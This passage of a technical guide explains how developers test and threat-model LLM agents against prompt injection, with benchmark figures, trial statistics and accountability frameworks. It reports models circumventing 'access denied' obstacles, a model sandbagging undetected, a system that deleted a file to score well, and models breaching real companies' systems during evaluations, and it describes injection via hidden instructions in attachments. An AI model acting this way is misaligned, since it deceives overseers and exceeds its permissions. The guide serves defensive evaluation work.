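|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do? | Run a campaign of fake social media accounts |
| Propensity | What does it tend to do when nobody is attacking it? | Look for a way round an "access denied" message |
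| Robustness | How well does it withstand attack? | Ignore instructions hidden in a web page |
| System | How does the whole product behave? | Handle the same web page with the product's safeguards switched on |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For its capability test, Anthropic simulated several weeks of social media and told the model either to discourage people from voting or to inflame social divisions. The test used a version of Opus 5 with less training in refusing harmful requests, and that version scored medians of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 on the two tasks. The ordinary version refused both. Testing only the ordinary version would have shown that it refuses, but not how much help someone could get by overcoming the refusals.

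Propensity tests often put an obstacle in front of the model and record what it does next. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round such obstacles in 64% of OpenAI's runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Refusal tests also need a matching set of legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests to Anthropic's coding agent than Opus 5 did (92.4% compared with 89.0%), but it helped with fewer of the legitimate ones (91.6% compared with 99.8%).

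Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which may make them behave better than they would in ordinary use. They could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to. OpenAI also warns that seeing no failures in its tests does not prove that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

The developer of the booking platform's support agent needs to know how the agent responds to hostile emails, and whether it sends data to the wrong person even when there is no attacker. She can mostly ignore the capability tests, because leaking a customer's record takes no unusual ability.

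### From a decision to a threshold

Testers can easily measure something that has no bearing on any decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision and deriving the test from it in five steps, with an example from cybersecurity. Gekker, Segal and colleagues work at Pattern Labs, a company that designs such tests.

1. **Decision.** A decision maker has to say whether developers may release an AI system. Experts will interpret the results for her. She is concerned only with the next year and her own state.
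2. **Threat model.** A software developer without security training uses the system to attack the critical infrastructure where he works, such as a power company.
3. **Risk scenario.** This adds particulars such as the type of target and the period. If the state has no nuclear plants, the testers can leave them out.
4. **Critical capability.** The attacker already knows how to program and is already inside the network, so help with either would make little difference. He does need help with lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to more important ones while remaining able to run malicious code.
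5. **Threshold.** The AI system counts as dangerous if its code spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. The testers can run it against the security products that the state's infrastructure uses or will use within the year.

A capability is critical if it removes a bottleneck for the attacker, helps with the hardest part of the work, or makes much larger attacks possible. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on the threshold before testing begins, because arguing about its meaning does much more damage once the results are in.

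The paper doesn't explain why the threshold is 10%. An attacker with seven independent attempts at that rate would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. But an insider whose first attempt sets off an alarm may never make a second. The right threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker will get, which the example doesn't specify. The paper also reports no experiment on whether tests designed this way lead to better decisions.

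In the cybersecurity example, the attacker uses the model as a tool. A customer who sends the booking platform a hostile email is attacking the model itself, so the fourth step is to name a critical failure instead of a critical capability. The rest of the chain works the same way.

### A test for the support agent

The developer has to decide whether the agent may send replies to customers or only draft them. The threat is a malicious customer who emails the agent. In the risk scenario, he obtains another customer's booking record within a year of launch. The critical failure is that the agent reads his email and then sends out information from another customer's record.

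To set the threshold, she has to estimate how many attempts she will face and decide how much risk to accept. Suppose she expects 50 hostile emails in the year and accepts a 5% chance that at least one succeeds. The formula for rare failures at scale also works for repeated attacks. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

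1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, as it did for the refund assistant's attacker. Setting *k* to 50 and the result to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.001, so her threshold is about one disclosure in 1,000 attempts. If she expected 500 hostile emails, the threshold would be about one in 10,000.

She then needs enough trials to show that the agent is below the threshold. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no disclosure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

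(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean trials, it is about one in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a disclosure. The true rate may be lower than the bound.

If a company ran only 100 trials and saw no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, at least one of 50 hostile emails would succeed 78% of the time. Failures as rare as one in a million matter for products used on a massive scale, and ruling them out would take three million trials without a failure.

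| Part | Specification for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Setting | A copy of the whole product with its real instructions, tools, permissions and filters. The database contains invented customers, each with a unique code in their record. Outgoing emails, web requests and image links work normally, but the test software captures them |
| Attacker | A customer who can send emails with attachments and read the replies. He knows what the agent does but has not seen its instructions |
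| Success condition | Any part of another customer's record, in plain or encoded form, reaches the attacker or another outsider |
| Trials | 3,000 different attacks, with the database and the agent's memory reset after each; also 300 ordinary emails, of which the agent must deal correctly with at least 95% |
| Decision | No disclosures and enough ordinary emails handled: the agent may send replies. Otherwise it only drafts them, and the developer fixes the fault and tests again with new attacks |

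Several of these details come from mistakes that Gekker and colleagues found in other tests. Some testers cut off internet access for safety, but real attackers have it, so this copy keeps its outgoing connections. A model may have been trained on a published test and reproduce the answer, so the developer should write new attacks. Programs can also pass in unintended ways. One system was supposed to produce output identical to a certain file. It deleted the file, produced nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. A support agent that crashed on every odd attachment would also look very secure, so the test includes ordinary emails.

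The evaluation should use attacks that suit this product. Van hamme and colleagues describe an attachment with instructions in hidden comments or invisible characters. The agent can read the instructions, look up the records and send them out in a single turn, before anyone can step in. The test should therefore count the first disclosure as a successful attack, even if the agent would have apologised in its next message.

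A pass-or-fail result does not show how close the attacker came, so the developer should also record whether the agent followed the planted instruction and whether it opened another customer's record. If the agent opened other customers' records in 200 trials and a filter blocked the data each time, the product has passed but depends heavily on the filter. Gekker and colleagues use "residual risk" to mean the risk that remains if nobody bypasses the safeguards. That assumption is too generous for this test, so the attacker must be free to attack the filter as well.

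One disclosure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about one in 630. It would then be better for the developer to fix the fault and start the test again than to extend it. About 4,750 trials with only that one disclosure would bring the bound back to one in 1,000, but extending a test only when it goes badly gives an unsafe agent a second chance to pass by luck.

### Why attempts are not independent

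Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption because he learns from his failures. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again with a better one. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>),

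where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance that attempt *i* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. If the chance stays at 1%, 20 attempts succeed at least once 18% of the time. If it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the figure is 90%.

The 3/*n* rule is also less useful against adaptive attackers. The 3,000 clean trials bound the success rate only for attacks like those in the test, and a determined customer will look for a different kind. The developer can partly address this by hiring testers who see the agent's replies and revise their attacks for as long as they like. Each tester's whole campaign counts as one trial. If thirty campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10% per campaign. This is much higher than one in 1,000, but it applies to a more dangerous attacker.

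Repeating the same attack causes a similar problem. If she sends 30 emails 100 times each, she learns a lot about how consistently the agent handles those 30. But her effective sample size for estimating the chance that a new email will work is closer to 30 than to 3,000.

Differences between scenarios, by contrast, make the repeated-attempts formula overestimate the risk when it is applied to an average success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in one scenario and no chance in nine others. After 100 attempts in each scenario, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in the first and never in the others, so the share of scenarios broken would be 10%. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, from which the formula gives a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts.

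Published results show this pattern. The success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts was 63%, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reported, but the formula predicts 99% from the rate for one attempt. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15 of 2,800. The formula predicts at least one success in about nine scenarios, but all the successes were in one, where the rate was about 7.5%. The average would badly mislead a developer whose product resembles that scenario, so she should look for results by scenario.

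### Prompt-injection results in 2026 system cards

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Its attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make agents leak data, destroy files or send money. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks covering 28 scenarios. These attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks.

| Model | Attack set | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
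|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 | Not stated | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | Not stated | 8.5% |

Comparisons within each set are more reliable than comparisons between the sets. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set, so that set is probably harder. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The results therefore don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Within each set, both companies' newest models in the table did much better than the ones before them.

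OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in its internal test, up from 96.23%. A failure rate of 0.21% would give about a 3% chance of at least one successful attack in 15 independent attempts, whereas the Gray Swan figure is 8.5%. The tasks differ, so the two figures needn't match. But the internal test uses GPT-Red, and OpenAI also trained Astra to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack. A model will do better against an attacker it was trained to resist, so the external Gray Swan test is the better guide to how Astra would perform against a new attacker.

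Anthropic tested its models against more persistent attackers, with and without safeguards. For coding and computer use, the safeguard was a set of probes that look for planted instructions in tool outputs. For browsing, it was auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. The table gives the results with extended thinking on. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

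| Task and attempts per scenario | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.41%; 11 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 | Mythos 5 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 0.46%; 3 of 14 |
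| Computer use, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Browsing, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Browsing, 10 | Mythos 5 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Browsing, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |

These attackers had an advantage over most real ones because they could practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts undetected. But the coding attacker had practised on earlier models, and when Anthropic published the card it was still setting up the public bug bounty that would test Opus 5 directly.

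The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on browsing tests with no failures in 129 scenarios. That gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 2.3% of scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the bound to 0.23%, but the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent. Either bound applies only to attacks like those Anthropic's testers wrote. The result is good evidence that auto mode stops most such attacks, but someone may still find one that works.

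Results reported "with safeguards" should also include a date and a product name. Anthropic reported that in an earlier test of its browser extension, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards made little difference, if any. Each figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the gap between 8.0% and 7.6% could easily be chance.

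Developers can't always get such figures. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not separate results by type of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates of this kind. The Astra card now covers repeated attempts, at least for the Gray Swan benchmark.

### Does a good model score mean a safe product?

The first requirement for a model evaluation is that it resemble the product, because a model that resists more than 99% of attacks in one setting may resist far fewer in another. Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate in the coding rows above without safeguards, at 0.45%, but its rate in browsing was 29.7%. The attackers and scenarios differed as well as the tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of browsing alone. Still, choosing Mythos 5 for a browsing agent because of its coding score would have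 been a serious mistake.

A product can also leak data when nobody attacks it. OpenAI gave Astra tasks in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra normally receives a policy on when to ask the user before acting, and OpenAI ran the tests with and without it.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
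|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates will be lower in ordinary work. But a model that resisted 99.79% of planted instructions still sent data to the wrong place 4.5% of the time. On the booking platform, a similar mistake might send one Maria Garcia's invoice to another customer with the same name. The developer's test with hostile emails would miss this, so she should also include some ordinary requests from customers with similar names.

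Other faults lie entirely in the software around the model. In the attack on Claude Cowork that Willison described, the list of approved websites included a service where the attacker had an account. A model that scored better would have made the attack harder to start, but no model evaluation would have revealed the flaw in the list.

A good score is useful for choosing between models if the test is close to the intended use. It makes the system evaluation more likely to succeed, but the developer still has to run that evaluation.

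### Does a failed model test mean an unsafe product?

The clearest counterexample comes from the browsing results, in which Mythos 5 followed planted instructions at least once in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Permissions can have the same effect, as in Van hamme and colleagues' ratings for the booking platform. The platform's developer cannot require a model that never obeys planted instructions, because no available model meets that requirement.

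A failed model test is much more serious when no other safeguard would catch the model's errors. If no classifier or nurse checks the clinic assistant's advice about fasting, the product gives wrong advice as often as the model does. The developers then have to change the model, add a check or stop the assistant from answering questions about fasting.

A model's own resistance to attacks matters even when safeguards work, because it determines how serious a safeguard failure would be. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of the attacks that get past the model. If 30% of attacks get past the model, 0.3% of all attacks succeed. If only 0.5% get past it, 0.005% succeed. If someone switches the safeguard off by mistake, the success rates rise to 30% and 0.5%.

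That calculation assumes the safeguard works equally well with both models, which is not always true. In Anthropic's coding test, the probes reduced successful attacks by about 70% for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but by only 9% for Mythos 5. The Mythos figure is rough because it is based on about 36 successes without probes and 33 with them. The probes may help Mythos 5 less because attacks subtle enough to succeed against it are also hard for the probes to recognise. A developer who changes models therefore can't reuse the old estimate of how much her safeguards help.

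A safeguard can change which model the customer gets. When certain safety classifiers detect a problem, Anthropic's products switch the conversation from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found this combination slightly less aligned than Opus 5 alone on some measures, but believes it is safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. The switch could also make a support agent more vulnerable to planted instructions, which succeeded about 12 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5 in the coding test. If the booking platform used such an arrangement, the developer should test it with emails that trigger the switch and check whether the second model protects customers' records as well as the first.

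## Passing findings between layers through the development lifecycle

The developer of the booking platform can restrict her agent's tools and test it with hostile emails, but she can't retrain the model or repair the service that hosts it. The companies that can do those things don't know what her agent is for. So the company that discovers a fault often can't repair it, and has to pass the finding on in a form that another company can use.

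Findings move between layers in both directions. If tests show that the model follows instructions hidden in attachments, the developer may have to restrict which records her agent can open. If a customer's email tricks the agent, the model's maker can add a similar email to its tests, or the hosting company can build a control that also protects its other customers.

### What to hand over

A usable handover has six parts: the finding, its evidence, the assumption it breaks, an owner, a deadline and a test for closing it. The table gives two invented examples. In one, the developer's tests reveal a weakness in the model that she has to deal with in the application. In the other, the drafting aid follows an instruction in Polish planted in a patient's email to the clinic, even though the clinic has the cloud vendor's filter switched on.

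| Part | From a model weakness to the application | From an incident to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Instructions hidden in attachments make the agent look up other customers' records | The filter lets through an instruction in Polish |
| Evidence | 200 of 3,000 trials, with transcripts, model version and settings; another filter stopped the data each time | The clinic's settings, and an invented email that causes the same fault in 12 of 200 trials |
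| Broken assumption | The agent opens only the sender's own booking | The filter works equally well in every language that patients use |
| Owner | The booking platform's developer | The vendor's filter team, with a named person at the clinic to follow it up |
| Deadline | Before the agent may send replies | The clinic stops using the aid on Polish emails today; the vendor answers within five working days |
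| Closing test | The database refuses to open another customer's record even when a tester issues the command directly, and 3,000 new attacks cause no disclosure | On 300 new Polish emails, the filter misses no more planted instructions than it does in English, and blocks no more harmless emails |

The broken assumption is easy to leave out of a report, but including it helps the recipient make a wider repair. If the clinic reports only one bad letter, the vendor may just block that wording. If it reports that the filter seems weaker in Polish, the vendor can check other languages too. The clinic can also search its own threat model for other places where it relied on the filter.

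The evidence should include both a transcript and a failure rate. The clinic can't send a patient's email to a vendor without good reason, so it has to invent one that causes the same fault. If the invented email doesn't cause the fault in any of 200 trials, the fault may still occur in up to about 1.5% of cases, so the vendor shouldn't dismiss the report.

The owner of a finding has to be someone who can change the faulty part. When that person works for another company, the clinic can't impose a deadline, so it needs a restriction it can apply itself in the meantime. Both sides should agree on the test for closing the finding before the repair begins, because otherwise the team that makes the repair also decides whether it worked. The records belong in the system where developers already track their work, as some developers in the 2026 field study requested.

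### From design to operation

The next table gives an example of a finding moving each way at every stage of development.

| Stage | From the model or platform to the application | From the application to the model or platform |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A model's documentation reports a high rate of successful injections, so the developer removes a tool | The use-context record shows that patients write in Polish, so the clinic asks the vendor for test results in Polish |
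| Build | The vendor changes a filter's default setting, so the developer sets it explicitly | The agent needs access to one booking at a time, so the hosting company adds a narrower permission |
| Verification | A model test shows that the agent opens the wrong records, so the developer restricts the database | The agent confuses two customers with the same name, so the model's maker adds the case to its tests |
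| Release | The maker can't resolve a known weakness, so the developer warns customers about it | A trial with a few customers overloads the service, so the hosting company adds a limit for each customer |
| Operation | The maker announces a new version, so the developer repeats her tests before switching | A leak reveals a gap in the platform's logs, so the hosting company records more |

The application is usually fixed before the model, because its developer can remove a permission in an afternoon, whereas the model's maker may have to retrain it. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) advises organisations to consider the time and cost of rebuilding a model when they respond to a vulnerability. It also recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version.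 It suggests being ready to continue without the model, which the clinic could do by having receptionists handle refunds.

A finding against the model should stay open after one application adds a restriction, because the weakness remains in every other product built on that model. The application developer can close her own record once the database blocks the wrong lookups. The model's maker needs a separate record, with its own owner and test, because someone is likely to close a shared record after the first repair.

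### CoSAI's chatbot example

CoSAI illustrates its framework with an example in which a prompt injection gets past a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. It gives each of the four parties a duty. The right-hand column adds what each could do after the leak.

| Party | Duty according to CoSAI | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Answer for the model's susceptibility to injection and document known weaknesses in its model card | Add the attack to its tests and correct the card |
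| Cloud or platform provider | Supply infrastructure protections, such as isolation between customers, that limit the damage | Confirm that no other customer's data leaked |
| Application developer | Build guardrails, check inputs, and keep the chatbot away from personal data | Limit each conversation to the records of the customer who logged in |
| Organisation using the chatbot | Classify its data, decide what the chatbot may access, and maintain procedures for incidents | Correct the access decision and tell the people affected |

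CoSAI expects this division to end the argument in which the model's maker blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. The division is an improvement because it gives each party something specific to check. The two most useful repairs are also clear. The organisation should not have given the chatbot access to every customer's data, or the developer should not have built it to have that access. Isolating the cloud company's customers from one another would not have prevented the leak, because the chatbot used its own authorised connection to the database. The cloud company might therefore have done everything CoSAI asks of it.

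The model provider's duty is harder to apply. Nobody can rule out prompt injection, so being accountable for "susceptibility" has to mean keeping the rate at which the model obeys planted instructions below some limit in some test. CoSAI specifies neither the limit nor the test. Unless a contract does, the model provider can call the leak a documented limitation while the developer calls it a defect.

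CoSAI also doesn't specify who should detect, contain and remove the attack in this incident. It instead supplies a prompt that readers can give to a language model, along with the framework, to answer those questions. The clinic would be wise to agree on the answers with its vendors before an incident rather than treat the model's answer as an agreement.

### A fault that no single layer can repair

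CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result even if others do the work. The chatbot leak is an easy case for this rule because the developer can fix it by restricting access to the database. The booking platform's support agent is a harder case because it has to read emails from strangers and send out booking details.

Suppose three controls protect the customers' data, and each party agrees to a limit. The model's maker promises that its model will obey at most 5% of planted instructions. The cloud vendor promises that its filter will miss at most 20% of the attacks that succeed against the model. The developer accepts that her check on outgoing messages may miss 20% of the remainder. If every party only just meets its limit, the share of attacks that cause a disclosure is

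0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.002,

or one in 500. The developer's threshold was one in 1,000. All three parties have kept their promises, every component has an accountable party, and the product still fails.

Any one of the three could bring the product back within the threshold by halving its own failure rate, but the rule doesn't determine which one should. That depends on what each improvement costs and how it affects legitimate users. Someone therefore has to be accountable for the total rate as well as for each control. The obvious choice is whoever offers the product to customers, here the developer, because she knows how much a disclosure would harm them and can withdraw the product. She can also change the limits when a new model makes one of them unrealistic.

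CoSAI's framework can accommodate this because it sometimes states its rule for each "activity" instead of each component, and keeping disclosures below a threshold is an activity. Under the framework, the people who govern an organisation's AI systems should also keep a register of risks with owners and deadlines. But the organisation can't tell from the layers alone who should own a risk that depends on all of them.

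Some of CoSAI's own assignments are also hard to reconcile with the rule. Its table of evidence names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, though CoSAI could argue that a layer contains many components. CoSAI also makes the "model providers" accountable for consistent safety features when an application uses several models, which is harder to defend because no maker can ensure that its model is consistent with a competitor's. The application's developer would have to test the models together and decide whether the differences are acceptable.

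### What carries findings between companies

**Model and system cards** carry findings from a model's maker to the companies that use the model. CoSAI's minimum evidence from a model provider includes the card, training data documentation, bias tests, red-teaming results and a list of software components. A card doesn't include what customers discover after it is written unless the maker revises it.

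**Vulnerability reports** can go the other way. A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires both developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy and maintain one, to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The woman running the booking platform is both. Booth and colleagues want such policies to cover vulnerabilities in models. Model vulnerabilities fit poorly into a procedure designed for conventional software, where a report usually describes a flaw in one version and a patch removes it. After a report that a model obeys 6% of certain instructions, the next version may still obey 2% of them.

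ETSI says much more about information going to customers than about information coming back from them. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, so that operators can include those threats in their own threat models. Operators must then tell users. Developers should also share their test results. No ETSI provision requires an operator to report an incident to the model's maker.

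**Contracts** can fill that gap. Booth and colleagues describe agreements that name the party responsible for each security practice and how that party will prove it has done the work. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to contracts, regulation and company policy, so its framework doesn't entitle the clinic to compensation. For the clinic, useful terms would include:

- notice before the model changes, and access to the old version while the clinic tests the new one
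- a named contact who must answer reports by a fixed date
- prompt notice of incidents that may have affected the clinic's data
- test results for the version and settings that the clinic actually uses.

ETSI supports the first of these, advising developers to offer previews of model changes and separately numbered versions of their service. A small clinic may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms, but it can still choose a different vendor or give the product fewer permissions.

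**Article 53 of the EU AI Act**, as adopted in 2024, makes sharing some of this information a legal duty. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and allow them to meet their own obligations. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

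That list doesn't include the provider's evaluation results, which belong in separate technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. A provider could therefore supply every item on the list without revealing how often its model follows planted instructions. A customer could argue that understanding the model's limitations requires that figure, but the Article also protects trade secrets. It exempts openly licensed models with published weights unless they pose a systemic risk.

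### What customers still can't see

Training data is the largest gap. Booth and colleagues only suggest that makers consider disclosing where it came from, and acknowledge that makers can't fully track how they collected and processed data and trained a model on it. If the clinic asks whether someone could have poisoned the model's training data, it may find that nobody knows.

Customers may also miss changes to a hosted model. ETSI advises developers to log changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a system works, but sharing that log is optional. The clinic could find that its assistant behaves differently without learning that the vendor changed an instruction.

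ETSI requires developers to announce security updates, but it doesn't explicitly require them to tell customers whether anyone exploited the fault before the update. Without that information, a customer can't decide whether to search its own records for signs of a leak.

Audit reports provide only part of the missing information. The minimum evidence CoSAI expects from a cloud provider is a SOC 2 Type II report (an independent audit of a company's controls over a period), a summary of penetration tests and a commitment to respond to incidents within a set time. These help the clinic judge whether the provider manages access and keeps its service running. They would not show whether the filter works in Polish, so the clinic has to test that itself.

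### When the standards require a threat model

Microsoft, NIST and ETSI have each extended secure development to AI, but they differ on when they require threat modelling. Microsoft's February 2026 account of its secure development lifecycle for AI lists threat modelling as one of six areas, alongside monitoring, memory, agents' identities and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown. SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, adapts NIST's general advice on secure software. ETSI's standard is EN 304 223.

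| | Microsoft's SDL for AI | NIST SP 800-218A | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threat model | No stage given | During design, as a high-priority task | Required of developers and operators, under "secure design" |
| Repeating it | No triggers given | Consider periodic updates for later versions of the model | Required when someone adds or changes a setting, at any stage; regular reviews recommended |
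| Repeating tests | No rule given | Recommended after retraining or when someone adds a data source | Required for released models that an organisation intends to use; recommended after major updates |
| Deployment and operation | Included | Outside its scope | Included |

Microsoft's account says that repeating threat modelling matters because new models, new tools and changes in agents' behaviour arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle. But it describes an approach and leaves detailed guidance for later, so a team couldn't use it to decide whether a particular change needs a new threat model. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* is slightly more specific. It places threat modelling in a "Map" phase, in which teams identify risks before measuring and managing them, and mentions reviews before deployment.

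NIST's advice is clearer about the first threat model than about later ones. Booth and colleagues distinguish recommendations, which organisations should follow, from considerations, which they should think about following. Retesting a retrained model is a recommendation, but updating the threat model for a new version is only a consideration. An organisation could therefore follow all the recommendations and run its old tests on a model with new abilities, without asking whether those abilities create new threats. A product in operation also needs other guidance.

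ETSI makes the strongest demand. It is more sensible to read it as requiring someone to check each change against the existing threat model and reopen only the parts it affects. A literal reading would be unworkable, because a clinic that adjusts its assistant's settings every week would have to repeat the whole process every week. The standard is also slightly inconsistent, because it defines threat modelling as part of design and development but requires it at every stage of the life cycle.

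ETSI's examples of AI-specific attacks could also mislead a team that buys its model. The examples are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Prompt injection, which matters more to the booking platform, appears in the standard's introduction but not among these examples.

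### When to reopen the threat model

A team can combine these rules into a list of events and the assumptions that each event is likely to break.

| Event | Assumption that may no longer hold | First check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The old test results still apply, and the safeguards still work as well with this model | Repeat the system evaluation |
| New tool or permission | A hijacked agent can't do much damage | Add the new routes to the attack trees |
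| New data source | Only trusted people can write what the model reads | Find out who can change the source |
| New group of users | Users understand the product's limits and write in the languages already tested | Update the use-context record and repeat the user tests |
| Incident | The control that failed was reliable | Look for other threats that depend on that control |
| Changed setting | The filters and limits are as the threat model describes them | Compare the live settings with the record |

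None of the three documents lists a new group of users as a trigger, which is a serious omission for a product like the clinic's. If the clinic takes over a practice whose patients mostly speak Polish, its threat model may immediately be out of date.

Incidents at other companies should also count as findings. Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring public databases of vulnerabilities and incidents, and reviewing software for flaws similar to those already found. Most of these reports will be irrelevant to the clinic, and someone can usually tell in a few minutes by checking whether the clinic's threat model relies on whatever failed.

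Some changes are unannounced, so the clinic also needs regular checks. Suppose it sends 100 different hostile emails to a test copy of its assistant every night, and the assistant normally obeys one of them. If an unannounced change to the model raises the rate to 7%, an alarm triggered by four or more obeyed emails has a 93% chance of sounding on the first night. With no change, it would sound by chance about once every 54 nights, which is a tolerable amount of extra work.

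CoSAI recommends reviewing the level of autonomy every quarter for agents that act without approval for each step. For the most autonomous agents, it also recommends testing the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. The quarterly review would also be a good time to look for new uses and new groups of users.

### Automated checks during the build

Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues and automated tests check before anyone merges it into the main version of the program. Leath and Huang added their MAESTRO scanner, TITO, to these tests. It scanned their example agent in about three seconds. TITO posts the threats it finds as a comment on the pull request, with the affected code and suggested fixes, and can block the merge if a threat is serious enough.

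Written threat models go out of date when a developer adds a tool or edits the system prompt. Warning the developer while she is still working on the change addresses this weakness, because she can still revise it easily. Leath and Huang say that teams who work this way add more permission checks, but they give no figures.

Deciding when to block a merge is difficult. Leath and Huang scanned dozens of agents and reported critical findings in every one that had tools. A rule that blocks any code with a critical finding would block every change to such an agent, even a spelling correction. They instead compare the threats before and after a change and show only the difference. This makes the check usable but hides the older threats, so someone still has to decide which of those to accept and review that decision later. The volume of advice is also a problem, as TITO produced 204 recommendations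 for one moderately complex agent.

The scanner also misses much of what belongs in a threat model. It covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers, because it reads code. A hosted model can change without a pull request, and so can a setting on the vendor's website, the contents of a document index or the group of people using the product. The code for the clinic's refund limit may look safe even when the limit is ten times too high. Leath and Huang plan to detect when a threat model has become out of date and to add data from running systems, but had not yet done so when they wrote.

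Build checks are therefore good at detecting new tools, permissions and data flows, but they are a poor substitute for the rest of the threat model. A team should measure a scanner's accuracy before letting it block merges. The team could prepare 60 dangerous changes to a copy of its product, such as removing a permission check. If the scanner catches all 60, its true miss rate for changes of that kind is probably below 5%. The team should also count how many harmless changes the scanner blocks, because developers who see too many false alarms will find ways to bypass it.

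### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

Tests can cause incidents as well as reveal them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player tries to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Another company, Irregular, provided the test environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

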